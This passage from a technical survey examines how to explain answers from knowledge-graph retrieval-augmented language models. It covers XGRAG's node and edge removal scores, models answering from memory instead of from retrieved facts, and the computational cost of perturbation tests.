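The right answer is a sequence, because each problem causes the next. Removing the middle node of the retrieved path fixed the model's answer, so the path seems to have misled the model. This is very useful for debugging, but in the system's explanation the user reads that this node was "the most important condition for answering the question", which sounds like a reason to trust the answer.

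The last two rows are also odd, because deleting only the relation changed the answer but deleting the whole triple didn't. Perhaps the answer changed because the line of text was broken, not because the fact was missing.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply the idea to free-form answers about stories. XGRAG retrieves a subgraph, merges nodes that name the same thing (such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson"), and has a language model write an answer, $a_0$. It removes each node or edge *p* in turn and has the model write a new answer, $a_p$. The importance of *p* is

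$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

where sim measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. XGRAG then divides all the scores by the highest one.

Merging the duplicates solves part of the redundancy problem, because the model can't use "Watson" instead when "Dr. Watson" is removed. On the Goldilocks story, turning off merging lowered XGRAG's F1 score from 0.71 to 0.41. Merging doesn't help when two different facts each support the answer.

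Like attention weights, the divided scores show only relative importance. If removing three facts changes the answer by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, XGRAG scores them as 1, 0.5 and 0.5. It would give the same scores for changes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40, so users should see the undivided numbers as well. Language models can also word an answer differently when they run the same prompt again, so developers should measure how much the answer varies between identical runs before they remove any facts.

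To evaluate XGRAG, Li and colleagues counted a fact as important if its text resembled the answer. This is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If the model answered from memory and ignored a matching fact in the prompt, XGRAG would score lower for correctly reporting that the fact made no difference. They acknowledge that relying on similarity may bias the results.

They compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex, which removes words or sentences from ordinary retrieved text:

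| What the method removes | F1 | Precision among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Words (RAG-Ex) | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Sentences (RAG-Ex) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Nodes (XGRAG) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Edges (XGRAG) | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Nodes did best by this standard. Edges, which are individual facts, did worse than sentences among the top 10%, although the paper's text describes XGRAG as better on every measure.

### Answers from memory

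Large language models learn many of the facts in a knowledge graph during training. In Di Francesco and colleagues' tests, G-Retriever answered 70.3% of the WebQSP questions correctly with the graph's text and 41.3% without it. Using the average graph token as well changed the 41.3% by only about a point, so those answers probably came from training. If the model would also answer all of those questions correctly with the text, 59% of its correct answers with the text didn't need the retrieved facts.

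When a model can answer a question from memory, removing the relevant fact from the prompt won't change the answer, even if the model read and used that fact. Changing the fact is more informative. If you replace "Jamaica → language_spoken → English" with "Jamaica → language_spoken → Portuguese" and the model answers "Portuguese", it is following the prompt. If it still answers "English", it is probably using its memory, though it might use the true fact when given it and reject the altered one as implausible.

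How often models prefer memory to the supplied text varies. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes conflicting early results. One study found that models often ignored the supplied text, while another found that they relied on it almost exclusively when retrieval was good. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to use memory for well-known facts and the supplied text when they are less confident. This tendency would explain some of the disagreement and suggests that graph explanations are least reliable for famous people and places.

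Combining a changed fact with facts learned in training is even harder for a model. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a premise that moves Paris to Italy. The model has to use the new country while keeping its other facts about Paris, but models often rely only on what they learned in training.

*TruthfulRAG* (2025) automatically looks for conflicts between the graph and the model's memory by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without each path from the graph. A path that makes the model less certain may contradict its memory. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) instead records where each answer came from. An answer scores 1 if a query on the graph produced it, 0.5 if the language model had to complete it, and 0 if it came from the model's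 memory alone. This only works for systems that run explicit queries, but it is much clearer than guessing an answer's source from attention.

### Cost and reliability

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them while it writes the answer. AT2 needs many removals to learn its trust values, but none to explain a new answer. Testing facts by removing them takes another run of the model for each node or edge. For a WebQSP subgraph with 18 nodes, that means 19 runs including the original. Testing every pair of nodes, to catch facts that can replace each other, would take another 153 runs.

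KGRAG-Ex reduces the number of model calls by changing only the retrieved path. It needed about 20 calls per explanation, while RAG-Ex needed 61 to 65 when it removed five tokens at a time. Li and colleagues report that one XGRAG retrieval uses fewer than 100 tokens, but that figure excludes the text the model reads to write each answer. G-Retriever's prompts average 610 tokens on WebQSP, so 19 runs would use about 11,600. That is manageable for checking a sample of answers or an important medical one, but it is a lot of computation for every answer in a busy service.

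The extra computation shows what happens when a fact is missing, which attention can only help to predict. A sensible compromise is to use AT2 to choose, say, five candidate facts, then remove each one in turn and rerun the model. This takes six runs regardless of the subgraph's size, but it will miss any important fact that AT2 ranks below the top five.

### Which earlier objections still apply

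Some of the problems with QA-GNN and similar systems are much smaller here. A language model reads the names of the concepts and relations, so it isn't limited to counting edges. The text can keep detailed relation labels that the older systems merged. The model also doesn't receive a separate subgraph for each wrong option, although GNN-RAG still supplies a path for every candidate answer, including the wrong ones. Deleting a fact does less to make the input unusual, because language models routinely process prompts of different lengths.

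A generative model can still answer without using the graph, and it now has more to draw on, because it can use what it learned in training as well as the wording of the question. Each token's representation also still mixes in information from other tokens, so high attention to the word "sea" may have little to do with the retrieved fact that contains it.

Retrieval still limits what the user can see. G-Retriever selects the subgraph mostly by similarity to the question, and the answer may depend on a fact that the model learned in training but that isn't in the subgraph.
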